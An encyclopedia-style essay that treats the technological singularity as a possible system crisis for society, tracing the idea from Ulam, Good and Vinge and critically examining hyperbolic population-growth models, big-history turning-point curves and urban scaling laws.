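# Technological singularity as a system crisis: can a society come through it, and what would help?

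## What a technological singularity and a system crisis are

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that existing ways of running society stop working. Many writers use the term more narrowly, for the moment when machines overtake human intelligence. Writers from several traditions in mathematics, economics and history also claim that ever faster change ends in a crisis of the whole social system, after which a society reorganises, breaks down or settles into an order it can no longer change.

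### Where the idea comes from

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) of a colleague who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in human life, which together seemed to be leading to an "essential singularity" in history, "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for instance by growing without limit. Ulam only paraphrased the conversation, and he did not mention intelligent machines in the paraphrase. Just before it, he reported von Neumann's fear that civilisation might come to value abstract science less. He also recorded that von Neumann had wrongly thought a new calamity extremely likely soon after the Second World War.

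The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined that engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a better one. Science would then advance explosively. The machines would also have to give political and economic advice to make up for the overpopulation and unemployment that their existence would cause, as medicine eliminated disease and robots took over the simpler work. Good wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, under the United Nations, so that rival machines would not come into conflict. His guess for the date was 1978.

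Three years later, Good (1965) went further in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. That phrase now usually means rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later quotations often omit that condition.

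It was the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge who gave the term its modern currency. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and would have been surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. Von Neumann, he thought, had still had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge superhuman intelligence was the essence of the thing, and without it people would merely get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. (A glut that a society cannot absorb is, as it happens, close to what the broader sense of the term describes.)

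Vinge also asked whether events can be "guided so that we may survive." He argued that governments could not stop the development, because every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage and a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. He did not trust physical confinement or rules built into the machine either. He thought people would still set the initial conditions, much as a small nudge starts an avalanche, but admitted that nobody may be able to tell which nudge is right.

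Later writers have separated these ideas. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, describes an intelligence explosion as a process in which AI builds smarter AI, and a "hard takeoff" as a sudden transition to superintelligence, which could happen without that process. It adds that researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, now rarely use the word "singularity" because authors have used it to mean such different things.

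### Nine meanings, two of them about society

Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of the term. Three describe the shape of growth: accelerating change, in which technology grows exponentially or faster; the inflexion point, at which growth is fastest and begins to slow; and infinite progress, which hardly anyone thinks possible. Self-improving technology means that better tools speed up the making of still better tools, and an intelligence explosion is the same loop among minds. The emergence of superintelligence is the arrival, by any route, of something smarter than people. A prediction horizon is a point beyond which nobody today can forecast. The last two, the phase transition and the complexity disaster, are the only ones directly about how a society holds together.

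A phase transition is a shift to a new form of organisation. The term comes from physics. When water freezes, its molecules stay the same but their arrangement changes. The cyberneticist Valentin Turchin described the social and biological version as a "metasystem transition", in which separate systems join into a larger one with a level of control above them. Single cells became many-celled organisms in this way. According to Sandberg, control at first does little more than coordinate the parts. Later the parts specialise, control becomes more effective, and the parts often come to depend on the whole. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen (2007) expected accelerating technology to end in such a transition, with humanity, its machines and most of the surrounding ecosystems working as one "global superorganism".

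That picture is hard to test. Sandberg objects that the transition remains undefined without a detailed account of the parts, and that nobody knows whether similar circumstances would produce similar forms of organisation. The economist Robin Hanson comes closer to measuring such transitions. According to Sandberg's summary, Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years to three eras of roughly steady growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial era, and each changeover took less time than one doubling in the era before it. If the pattern held, the next changeover would take less than about six years. But three eras are weak evidence for a pattern, and the figures for output in the remote past are themselves estimates.

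Hanson's history contains several singularities, which makes a future one seem less exceptional. Chaisson (2014) goes further in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*. He thinks the coming transition is real but unlikely to be more fundamental than many earlier ones in natural history. That may well be right on a cosmic scale, but a change that is routine in the history of complex systems can still be ruinous for those who live through it.

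The complexity disaster is a proposed explanation of how a society reaches a crisis. People keep adding connections because they bring gains. A larger city, for example, produces more per person and needs less infrastructure per person, so more people move in and connect further. But the same connections spread failures from one part of the system to another, and instability grows along with the gains until a crisis forces the system to behave differently.

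Under steady growth, a quantity doubles at equal intervals, such as every ten years. Under accelerating growth, the intervals shrink, for example from ten years to five, then to two and a half. A formula that continued this series would fit infinitely many doublings into a finite time, which is impossible for any real quantity. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Sandberg quotes, therefore interpret singularities in growth formulas as signs that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". The formula must fail before the date of its singularity, and it cannot be used to predict what will replace it.

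*A World of Views* (2014) describes three possible futures. One is collapse through a cascade of economic, political and military disasters. Another is a forceful attempt to control progress, which according to the paper would be about as violent as the collapse and would give up much of what progress brings. The third is abundance and flourishing. The argument rests on the premise that technology amplifies whatever it touches and so makes the world more connected and more fragile. The step from connection to fragility needs more support, because connections also bring help. A region with a failed harvest, for example, can buy grain from its neighbours.

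In a recent version of the claim, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use "singularity crisis" in *Save 2050* for the possibility that three accelerating trends (advancing AI, the growth of city economies, and the strain on climate and ecosystems) reach their limits in the same historical period because they share flows of money, energy and materials. They treat these as different phenomena, and call it plausible but not established that the first two will coincide.

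### Shock, system crisis, collapse, reorganisation, lock-in

Writers on the subject use "crisis" for anything from a bad year to the end of civilisation, so this section defines some terms, each with a historical example.

A shock is a sudden event that damages a society. An earthquake on 1 November 1755, followed by a tsunami and days of fire, destroyed most of Lisbon. The Portuguese crown, its army and its tax officials carried on, and the government rebuilt the city.

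A system crisis is a state in which a society's main institutions can no longer work together and must change or fail. France was in one by the late 1780s. The treasury could not meet its debts, the high courts refused to register new taxes, and the king had to summon the Estates General, an assembly that had last met in 1614. A poor harvest in 1788 made matters worse. The winter of 1709 had been a greater shock, killing several hundred thousand people in France, but the monarchy survived for another eighty years. The bad weather of 1788 came when the country's institutions were already blocking one another.

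Resilience is what France had more of in 1709: the ability to keep essential functions through a shock and recover or reorganise afterwards.

Collapse is a rapid and lasting loss of population, political order or basic services, and is much less severe than extinction. For example, fire and violence destroyed the palaces of Mycenaean Greece around 1200 BC. The palace officials disappeared, as did the script they used for their accounts, and Greeks did not write again for about four centuries. But they continued to live in Greece, in fewer and poorer settlements.

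In a reorganisation, a society replaces failed institutions with ones that work. After Napoleon routed the Prussian army in 1806, the king's ministers abolished serfdom, gave the towns self-government and rebuilt the army. In 1813 Prussia fought Napoleon again and was on the winning side.

Lock-in is an outcome in which a society's power structure or values become practically impossible to change. Sparta came near it. Its citizens lived off the labour of the helots, a subject people who far outnumbered them, and organised schooling and military service around keeping the helots down. The number of full citizens fell from about 8,000 in 480 BC to perhaps 1,000 a century later, but the Spartans still would not extend citizenship to more people. A Theban army eventually invaded and freed the helots of Messenia, but if a lock-in covered the whole world, there would be no outside power to end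 it. Sparta was resilient for a very long time, and most of the people it ruled suffered greatly for it, so resilience is not good in itself.

These don't have to come in a fixed order. Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that a government that suppresses an upheaval may strengthen the existing order and so delay change for decades or for good. He also argues that the technology need not come first. If enough customers believe that a bank is failing, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. In the same way, people who expect an AI breakthrough may strike, panic, ban AI or race to build it, and their reactions may break up the social order before the breakthrough happens. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", which could even prevent the technological one.

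Jedlička criticises a group of scenarios in which AI gradually takes over the work of institutions while people scarcely resist. He argues that these scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down, although past societies have often fought back against the circumstances that inventions created. This is a fair criticism of the scenarios' design, but it does not show that resistance will come in time. Jedlička acknowledges this. He offers his historical analogies as aids to thought, and allows that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before any eruption. A singularity and a visible crisis could therefore each occur without the other.

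### What it would mean to come through

"Survival" is too coarse a word for the outcome. Four separate tests are more useful.

- People survive: deaths do not rise far above the usual level, and the population suffers no lasting fall.
- Essential services continue. In a modern society these include food, water, power and medical care.
- The political order continues, or another replaces it without mass violence.
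- The society can still correct its course. Its members can find out that something is going wrong, argue about it, and change the rules or the rulers.

A society in lock-in can pass every test except the last, which is whether it can still correct its mistakes. A revolution may fail the test of political order but leave later generations better able to correct mistakes than earlier ones were.

The two halves of the Roman Empire show how much the answers can differ. In the West, the Vandals took Carthage in 439, and with it some of the government's richest sources of tax revenue. With less revenue the government could support fewer soldiers, so it lost more of the land it taxed. A large expedition to recover Africa failed in 468, and eight years later the general Odoacer deposed the last emperor in Italy. The Western state had lost the ability to correct its course well before then, and its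 political order ended after decades of war. How well services survived depended on the province. In Britain, coinage, wheel-made pottery and town life disappeared within a few decades of the end of Roman rule. In Italy, the senate still met and aqueducts still ran under Gothic kings.

The Eastern Empire outlived the Western one by nearly a thousand years, but it suffered heavy losses. In the seventh century Persian and then Arab armies took Syria and Egypt, the free bread in Constantinople stopped, and the city's population fell from several hundred thousand to perhaps fifty thousand. Between 695 and 717 revolts brought down seven emperors in a row. But the office of emperor, the law and the tax system survived, and the government rebuilt its army and provinces on simpler lines.

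Even this depends on whose fate one follows. Losing Egypt was a disaster for the emperor, but Egyptian farmers kept growing grain under new rulers, though it no longer went to Constantinople.

The question about a technological singularity divides in the same way, into four tests: whether people survive, whether they keep getting food and electricity, whether political power changes hands without mass killing, and whether the next generation can still undo what this one did. For each test, we can ask what decides the outcome if technology changes faster than institutions can cope with, and which institutions would improve the odds if a society had them in place beforehand. A measure that helps with one test may hurt on another. For example, a government strong enough to ration food through a breakdown may also be strong enough to refuse to give up power.

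## Why accelerating growth is read as a sign of a coming break

The argument for a coming break starts from a feedback loop. More people have more ideas, and better ideas make it possible to feed more people, so a large population grows faster than a small one. If nothing weakens the loop, growth is hyperbolic, and the formula for the population reaches infinity at a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity. The formula has to fail before then because no population can be infinite, but several writers go further and expect a crisis.

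### How a population formula reaches infinity

The economist Michael Kremer built the best-known version in 1993. As Sandberg sets it out, a society's total output Y depends on its technology A and its population L:

Y = Y₀(AL)^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1

Doubling the population without better technology less than doubles output, because the exponent is below 1. Twice as many farmers, for example, share the same land. Kremer assumed that output per person stays at subsistence level, since people have more children whenever there is a surplus. He also assumed that more people make more inventions and that inventors build on existing technology, so technology grows each year at the rate BL, where B is a constant and L is the population.

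If output per person cannot change, population can rise only as fast as technology allows, and the exponents fix the ratio: population grows (1 − α)/α times as fast as technology. Putting in BL for the growth rate of technology gives

dL/dt = cL², where c = B(1 − α)/α

Growth is therefore proportional to the square of the population. It follows that 1/L falls by the same amount, c, every year. It reaches zero at some date T, and at any earlier time t the population is

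L = 1/(c(T − t))

The population doubles each time the remaining time T − t halves. The table compares a hypothetical population that grows this way with one that grows exponentially, doubling every 500 years. Both start at 100 million, 1,000 years before T.

| Years left | Hyperbolic growth (millions) | Exponential growth (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 500 | 200 | 200 |
| 250 | 400 | 283 |
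| 125 | 800 | 336 |
| 62.5 | 1,600 | 367 |
| 31.25 | 3,200 | 383 |
| 0 | infinite | 400 |

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, show that a singularity appears whenever the growth rate rises with any positive power of the population, however small, so the square is not essential. Exponential growth is the special case in which the growth rate does not depend on population size. They also show that a singularity can appear with a constant population. If new technology depends on existing technology to the power θ and on capital to the power β, a singularity appears when θ + β is more than 1, even if neither exponent is more than 1 on its own.

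Many economists choose equations that exclude such explosions, arguing that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg rightly objects that a model can be useful without holding forever, and that one with a singularity may describe growth well until other factors take over.

According to Johansen and Sornette, Kremer used population estimates going back a million years and found that the growth rate rose roughly in line with population. This is some evidence for his theory, which also fits the history of regions that had no contact with one another. Technology advanced further in Eurasia and Africa than in the Americas, and further in the Americas than in Australia or Tasmania. The regional comparison is more persuasive because it does not depend on guesses about prehistoric populations, though it has only a handful of cases.

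### The date that has passed

In 1960, the Austrian-American physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had already published a curve almost identical to Kremer's hyperbola, in a *Science* paper titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". According to Shendruk's *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026), they fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population covering nearly two thousand years. Their formula was N = K/(T − t)^0.99, and the best fit for T was 2026.87.

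The predicted date, 13 November 2026, is von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, and pointed out that the paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that his real subject was the limits or controls that would have to take effect first.

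The predicted date, 13 November 2026, passed with about 8.3 billion people alive, according to the projection in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The formula had been fairly accurate for a surprisingly long time. It gives about 2.8 billion people for 1960, 3.6 billion for 1974 and 4.7 billion for 1987, when the actual totals were 3, 4 and 5 billion. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the date. By 1999 the formula was too high, giving 6.8 billion when there were 6 billion people, and for 2025 it gives over 130 billion.

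Checking the growth rate would have revealed the problem earlier than checking population totals. Under the formula, yearly growth is roughly one divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.6 per cent in 1963 and about 15 per cent in 2020. Actual growth peaked in 1963 at just over 2 per cent and had fallen below 1 per cent by 2020, according to Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. The acceleration therefore ended three years after the paper appeared, but the totals seemed to confirm the formula for another thirty years, so a match with totals is not enough to show that a growth formula still holds.

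Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. In Kremer's terms, the assumption about subsistence failed because output per person rose and parents did not respond by having more children. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development, women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, and the United Nations expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

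Technological growth could still accelerate after the end of the population explosion. Sandberg reports Heylighen's view that parents now invest more in each child, so improvements in technology matter more than the number of people. Sandberg thinks extremely rapid growth is likely if minds can be copied, as they could be with AI. The number of inventors could then grow without any births, and their inventions would again make it possible to support more inventors.

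### A singularity as a change of regime

Johansen and Sornette repeated von Foerster's calculation with data up to 1998 and got a critical time of 2052, plus or minus 10 years. They got 2053 from two centuries of the Dow Jones share index, and took the agreement as a sign that population and the economy drive each other.

The date is less certain than the ten-year margin suggests. A simple fit to world population gave 2078. Adding oscillations that quicken as the critical time approaches made the fit much closer but produced two solutions, 2056 and 2079. The margin comes from refitting the curve after adding or removing a few data points at either end, and one of the eight versions, which ended in 1970, disagreed with the rest. The paper acknowledges that population figures for past centuries all come from statistical models of some kind, so those models may have produced some of the curve's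 smoothness. The doomsday date published in *Science* in 1960 could also have been different. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page on which readers can adjust von Foerster's formula, suggests a date around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17, which also fit reasonably well.

Johansen and Sornette's curve predicted that the Dow Jones would be at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020, but the index ended 2020 at about 30,600. They had warned readers to be very cautious about the extrapolation, though mainly for the years close to the singularity.

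Their main argument, that a singularity in a formula is a sign of a change of regime, does not depend on an exact date. They knew that population growth was already slowing and put its peak in 1970, a little later than current estimates do. They argued that friction and finite size always round off a singularity in nature. For example, a coin spinning on a table wobbles faster and faster, and in theory would wobble infinitely often before coming to rest, but air and contact with the table stop it first. The peak in population growth came 80 years before the critical time, a gap of only 4 per cent of the two thousand years they studied. They therefore believed that humanity had already entered the transition.

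On this view, no invention of the familiar kind can postpone the end of the present era, because such inventions are already part of the feedback loop that accelerates growth.

This position is coherent but very hard to refute, because its supporters can read faster growth as the approach to the singularity and slower growth as its rounding-off. Growth that follows a hyperbolic curve must slow before the date at which the curve would reach infinity, so we cannot learn much about the cause from the slowdown.

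### Turning points since the origin of life

A bolder version applies the same curve to the whole history of life. It belongs to "big history", which treats cosmic, biological and human history as one story. The Australian economist Graeme Snooks, the Russian physicist Alexander Panov and others listed the major turning points in that story and found that the intervals between them get shorter.

Andrey Korotayev, who models history mathematically at HSE University in Moscow, prints two such lists in full in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). The first comes from Theodore Modis, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had already used it in *The Singularity Is Near*. It has 27 milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way through the first flowering plants, agriculture and the steam engine to the internet. The second list, Panov's, runs from the origin of life to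 the information revolution of about 1950, with the fall of the Communist bloc in 1991 added to close the last interval.

To turn a list into a curve, Korotayev divides one by the number of years between each event and the next. On Modis's list the Renaissance is 539 years before 2000 and the industrial revolution 225 years before, so the interval is 314 years and the rate is about 0.0032 turning points a year. He then looks for the formula that fits all these rates best. For Modis's list it is

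y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where y is the rate and t the year. For the Renaissance this gives 0.0036, which is close. In round numbers, the formula implies one turning point per thousand years around AD 29 and one per century around 1829. It becomes infinite in 2029.

The best date for Panov's list is 2027, but Panov himself used a different method. He assumed that each interval is shorter than the one before by a constant factor, which he estimated at 2.67, and calculated that the series ends in 2004. In the slides *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, Korotayev reports that the same method gives 2064 for human history alone, starting in the Middle Palaeolithic.

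| Data | Who fitted the curve | Date |
|---|---|---|
| World population to 1958 | Von Foerster | 2026 |
| World population to 1998 | Johansen and Sornette | 2052 ± 10 |
| Modis's milestones, as Kurzweil used them | Korotayev | 2029 |
| Panov's turning points | Korotayev | 2027 |
| Panov's turning points | Panov | 2004 |
| Panov's turning points, human history only | Panov's method | 2064 |
| Snooks's turning points | Nobody | None |

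Later writers have blurred these differences. In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Korotayev (2025) criticises Nazaretyan for writing that Snooks, Panov and Kurzweil had independently found a singularity around the middle of this century. Snooks never calculated a date. Kurzweil believed the growth was exponential, and exponential growth has no singularity.

### What the lists can prove

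Korotayev admits he had serious doubts about how Modis and Panov chose, described and dated their events. Some of the choices are odd. One of Modis's milestones combines the invention of zero, the fall of Rome and the Muslim conquests. Another groups the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs with the first primates and dates them to 54.6 million years ago, although Panov dates the dinosaurs' extinction to 66 million years ago. Modis began with the Big Bang, but Kurzweil left it out and started with the Milky Way.

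Korotayev changed his mind because Modis and Panov, who did not know of each other's work and used no common sources, produced lists of events with nearly the same curve. The curve accounts for more than 99.8 per cent of the variation in each list (an R-squared above 0.998). But he also shows that the lists have little in common between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. For example, Modis includes the first orangutan in that period, while Panov includes a new period of stone tools. If different events give the same curve, the most likely reason is that people divide up the past in the same way.

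People remember and record more recent events than distant ones. A historian might easily list five turning points since 1800 but would struggle to name five between 20,000 and 19,800 BC. A list also contains no events from after it was compiled, so its events cluster towards the compiler's own time, and the calculated date of the singularity often falls soon after it. Panov first presented his calculations in November 2003 and got 2004. Korotayev reports that the American historian Henry Adams, who made an early attempt in 1909, got 1921 by one calculation, though 2025 by another.

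The high R-squared is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. First, the time before the singularity ranges from ten billion years down to a few decades, and on a scale that wide, large errors barely affect the fit. For example, the formula predicts a gap of 1.07 million years between the first stone tools, 2.2 million years ago, and the next milestone, but the gap in Modis's list is 1.65 million years. Second, the two quantities on the graph are not independent. The gap between an event and the next one on the list can never be longer than the time from that event to the present, so only old events can have long gaps. Someone who always chose the next milestone halfway between the last one and today would get y = 2/(today − t), which is very close to Korotayev's formula.

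Korotayev's link with population is a better argument, because population figures, unlike turning points, aren't chosen from a list. He cites calculations by Alexey Fomin that population grew between 2.5 and 2.8 times from one turning point to the next, close to the factor of 2.67 by which Panov's intervals shrink. More people would mean more inventors and therefore earlier breakthroughs. The match is interesting but weaker evidence than it seems, because the two factors must agree if population and the rate of turning points both follow hyperbolas ending around 2027. The link with population also doesn't apply to the billions of years before there were people.

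### Slowing down without breaking down

Modis himself reads his milestones differently. He thinks that complexity grows along a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. Sandberg gives the equation for knowledge X with an upper limit K:

dX/dt = r(K − X)X

Growth is nearly exponential at first, is fastest when X reaches half of K, and then keeps slowing. Modis puts the fastest point at about the year 2000. If he is right, the supposed singularity is the period of fastest change in history, with roughly as much change still to come as there has been so far.

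Korotayev agrees that growth has begun to slow. He dates the change to about 1973 for population and world output and expects a long slowdown. The evidence is overwhelming for population but much weaker for technology, where the studies he cites date from 2020 or earlier, before today's AI systems. A 2025 article by Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev makes a very different forecast. It gives a probability close to one that human-level AI will arrive by 2027–2029 and open an era of technological singularity. The article bases this forecast of a fundamental change in human evolution partly on the same dates that have been used to support a slowdown.

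Even a correct date would leave open what happens to society. Johansen and Sornette listed several possibilities for the years around the critical time, including a severe recession, a smooth transition to an economy in balance with nature, and the settlement of other planets, followed centuries later by another singularity. In Rein Taagepera's model of population, technology and resources, which Sandberg describes, growth is hyperbolic at first. If resources run short before people learn to recycle, population levels off and probably falls. If people learn in time, the hyperbolic growth continues until it meets some other limit. The early curve is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which limit will come first.

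World population has been through such a change of regime. Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death". Instead birth rates fell, in most countries because couples wanted smaller families. The change caused suffering in some places, such as China, where the one-child policy led to forced abortions and sterilisations. Gibbs notes that many governments now worry about ageing populations and shrinking workforces. But there was no worldwide system crisis when growth stopped following the formula, and most people lived longer and ate better during that time.

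An argument from a failed formula to a crisis has to identify something people depend on and explain how the acceleration damages it. One candidate would be cities that need new inventions at ever shorter intervals to keep growing. Another comes from Nazaretyan, who thinks societies reached their turning points when their destructive power had outgrown their restraint. Either explanation could be right even if the turning points did not lie on a hyperbola.

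## When growth needs new inventions at ever shorter intervals

A city of two million people usually has more than twice as many patents and serious crimes as a city of one million, but fewer than twice as many petrol stations. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, measured such differences in the United States, China and Europe. They concluded that a growing city needs major innovations ever more often, or it will stagnate and may collapse. If they are right, acceleration harms a society because people eventually cannot invent fast enough to keep up.

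### Why larger cities produce more per person

For each quantity Y, Bettencourt and colleagues compared cities in the same country or region at about the same date and fitted the formula

Y = Y₀N^β

where N is a city's population, Y₀ is a constant and β is the exponent that fits best. If β is 1, a city with twice the population has twice as much of Y. If β is above 1, it has more than twice as much, and the scaling is superlinear. The last column of the table compares a city with one half its size.

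| Quantity | Exponent β (95% interval) | Data | Difference per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | 1.27 (1.25–1.29) | US, 2001 | +21% |
| New AIDS cases | 1.23 (1.18–1.29) | US, 2002–2003 | +17% |
| Serious crimes | 1.16 (1.11–1.18) | US, 2003 | +12% |
| Total wages | 1.12 (1.09–1.13) | US, 2002 | +9% |
| Total electricity use | 1.07 (1.03–1.11) | Germany, 2002 | +5% |
| Housing | 1.00 (0.99–1.01) | US, 1990 | 0 |
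| Road surface | 0.83 (0.74–0.92) | Germany, 2002 | −11% |
| Petrol stations | 0.77 (0.74–0.81) | US, 2001 | −15% |

Bettencourt and colleagues attribute the exponents above 1 to social contact. Residents of larger cities meet more people, so they exchange more ideas, do more business and catch more diseases. They also walk about 6 per cent faster for each doubling of population. Roads and cables have exponents below 1 because more people share each kilometre.

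### How an innovation resets the clock

A city uses its resources to maintain the people it has and to add new ones. If maintaining a person takes R a year and adding one takes E, then Y = RN + E(dN/dt). Putting in the scaling formula for Y gives the growth equation:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

When β is below 1, needs catch up with resources and the population levels off. When β equals 1, growth is exponential. When β is above 1, resources per person rise as the city grows, so the growth rate also rises and growth is hyperbolic.

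The date of the singularity is easiest to find without maintenance costs. Like 1/L in Kremer's model, 1/N^(β−1) then falls by the same amount every year, (β − 1)Y₀/E, and reaches zero after a time

t = E/[(β − 1)Y₀N₀^(β−1)]

where N₀ is the starting population.

No city gets that far, because resources run short first. If the shortage lowers Y₀ so much that the city can no longer maintain everyone, the feedback works in reverse. At β = 1.2, a city that loses half its people loses 56 per cent of its resources, so those who remain have less each and the decline continues. Growth requires a population above (R/Y₀)^(1/(β−1)), and a city below that level shrinks. (The main text of the article has these two cases the wrong way round.)

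A major innovation changes the terms of the equation and starts a new cycle, which postpones the singularity. But the new cycle starts with more people, so it is shorter. At β = 1.2, a tenfold larger population cuts the cycle to about 63 per cent of its former length (1/10^0.2). A city whose cycle lasted 50 years at a population of 100,000 would have about 32 years at one million and 20 years at ten million. The effect is much weaker at β = 1.07, the exponent for German electricity use, where a tenfold larger population cuts the cycle to 85 per cent.

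These figures assume that Y₀ and E stay the same. An innovation that doubles what a city of a given size produces also halves the time to the next crisis. Anything that increases the resources needed to add a person, such as longer schooling, postpones that crisis.

Bettencourt and colleagues estimate that the interval for a large city is a few decades. They assume that a person takes about 20 years to become productive, and get 50 years for a city of one million. That figure fits an exponent of about 1.1, but with an exponent of 1.2, their approximate formula gives only six years.

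Their evidence for the resets comes from New York. Its growth accelerated in several bursts, each shorter than the last, with brief slowdowns in between, and the lengths fit the formula at β = 1.09. But this is only one city, and an unusually successful one. A city can also evidently fall behind for a decade without collapsing. Even New York lost more than 800,000 people between 1970 and 1980 and came close to bankruptcy, yet by 2000 it had more inhabitants than ever before.

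### From a city to a civilisation

In *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, the planetary scientists Wong and Bartlett (2022) applied the model to whole civilisations to try to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations in a universe that seems to have room for many.

The argument starts from the view that contact between people causes superlinear scaling. The internet lets people interact without living near one another, so a connected world may behave like one enormous city, with β above 1. Its population and demand for energy would then approach a singularity. New energy sources would not be enough, because no finite supply can meet a demand that grows without limit. Only innovations that reset the growth equation would help, and the world would need them more and more often.

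Innovation takes time, however, partly because people first have to learn what is already known. Eventually, resets are needed faster than people can produce them. A civilisation that misses a single reset will probably fall back to a simpler way of life, an outcome Wong and Bartlett call "asymptotic burnout". They also expect disturbances to grow with a civilisation's power, and give climate change, nuclear war and misinformation as examples. Any of these could delay an innovation when there is no time to spare.

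Wong and Bartlett call the way out "homeostatic awakening", after homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its temperature and other conditions steady. A civilisation has to understand where its growth is leading, work out how to put stability and well-being ahead of growth, and make the change before burnout. In their view, research such as the 2007 article means that humanity has begun to understand, but nobody yet knows how to make the change. Astronomers would have trouble finding civilisations that succeed, because they stop expanding, or those that fail, because they collapse.

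Wong and Bartlett do not say how long the intervals are for the whole world. The approximate formula from 2007, applied to 8.3 billion people, gives an interval of about 20 years if the exponent is 1.1 and about one year if it is 1.2. Twenty years is roughly the time needed to raise and educate a generation, so at that interval humanity would be close to burnout now. A society that needed a fundamental innovation every year would already have failed. Since both exponents are within the range that Bettencourt and colleagues measured, we cannot use the formula to determine how near the danger is.

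According to Wong and Bartlett, artificial intelligence might raise the exponent because AI systems can interact without human limits on time and attention. They consider what would happen if the exponent rose above 2. Contact between people alone could hardly raise it that high, since the number of possible pairs grows only with the square of the population. For the exponent to exceed 2, the number of AI systems would have to grow faster than the number of people.

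### Whether the intervals add up to for ever

Wong and Bartlett write that for exponents between 1 and 2, the ever shorter intervals still add up to infinite time, so in theory a civilisation that never misses a reset can last for ever. Above 2, the total is finite, so no civilisation can continue beyond a certain date.

This is true only if the population grows by the same amount in each cycle, for example from one million to two million, then three million. The interval is proportional to 1/N^(β−1), so at β = 1.2 the intervals are proportional to 1, 1/2^0.2, 1/3^0.2 and so on, and their sum grows without limit.

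If the population doubles in each cycle, the result is different. Each interval is then 1/2^0.2, or about 87 per cent, of the one before. The total is

1/(1 − 0.8706) ≈ 7.7

times the first interval, however many resets there are. Wong and Bartlett do not give this calculation, but it follows from their formula. The table starts with an interval of 50 years.

| Cycle | Interval, equal additions (years) | Total so far | Interval, doubling (years) | Total so far |
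|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 44 | 94 | 44 | 94 |
| 10 | 32 | 373 | 14 | 290 |
| 20 | 27 | 664 | 3.6 | 362 |
| 50 | 23 | 1,404 | 0.06 | 386 |

With doubling, the total is finite for any exponent above 1, so the boundary at 2 disappears. Doubling also fits the model better. Equal additions at β = 1.2 would make the population grow only a little faster than linearly over many cycles, and much more slowly than exponentially. A society growing that slowly would already lack the runaway growth that was supposed to cause the trouble.

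No real population could follow the last two columns to the end, because by the twentieth cycle it would be more than 500,000 times its original size. Wong and Bartlett's reassurance no longer holds after this calculation, but the prediction of burnout still depends on whether the growth equation is right.

### Whether real cities follow the equation

The equation implies that large cities grow faster than small ones in percentage terms. At β = 1.2, a city ten times as large would grow about 1.6 times as fast, and maintenance costs would widen the gap. *Change in Artificial Land Use over time across European Cities* (2020) reviews several tests of whether growth depends on size. The results are mixed, but growth rates are largely independent of size. One common exception is a weak tendency for larger cities to grow faster, which matches the direction the equation predicts.

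Migration explains much of the rest. *The growth equation of cities* (Verbavatz and Barthelemy, 2020) uses records of moves between cities in the United States, France, Britain and Canada to build a different equation. In this equation, rare but very large movements of people dominate a city's growth, and cities rise and fall in rank much as they have in history. A city that falls behind loses people to other cities, but the population of the world as a whole depends only on births and deaths. At that scale, the 2007 equation and Kremer's model both fail because surplus resources no longer turn into more people.

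Bettencourt's later paper, *Urban growth and the emergent statistics of cities* (2020), also points away from a singularity. It starts from the difference between incomes and costs, which both rise with city size with the same exponent. Over nearly five decades, wages in 382 American metropolitan areas grew at rates that hardly depended on city size. Such growth is exponential, so it does not lead to a singularity.

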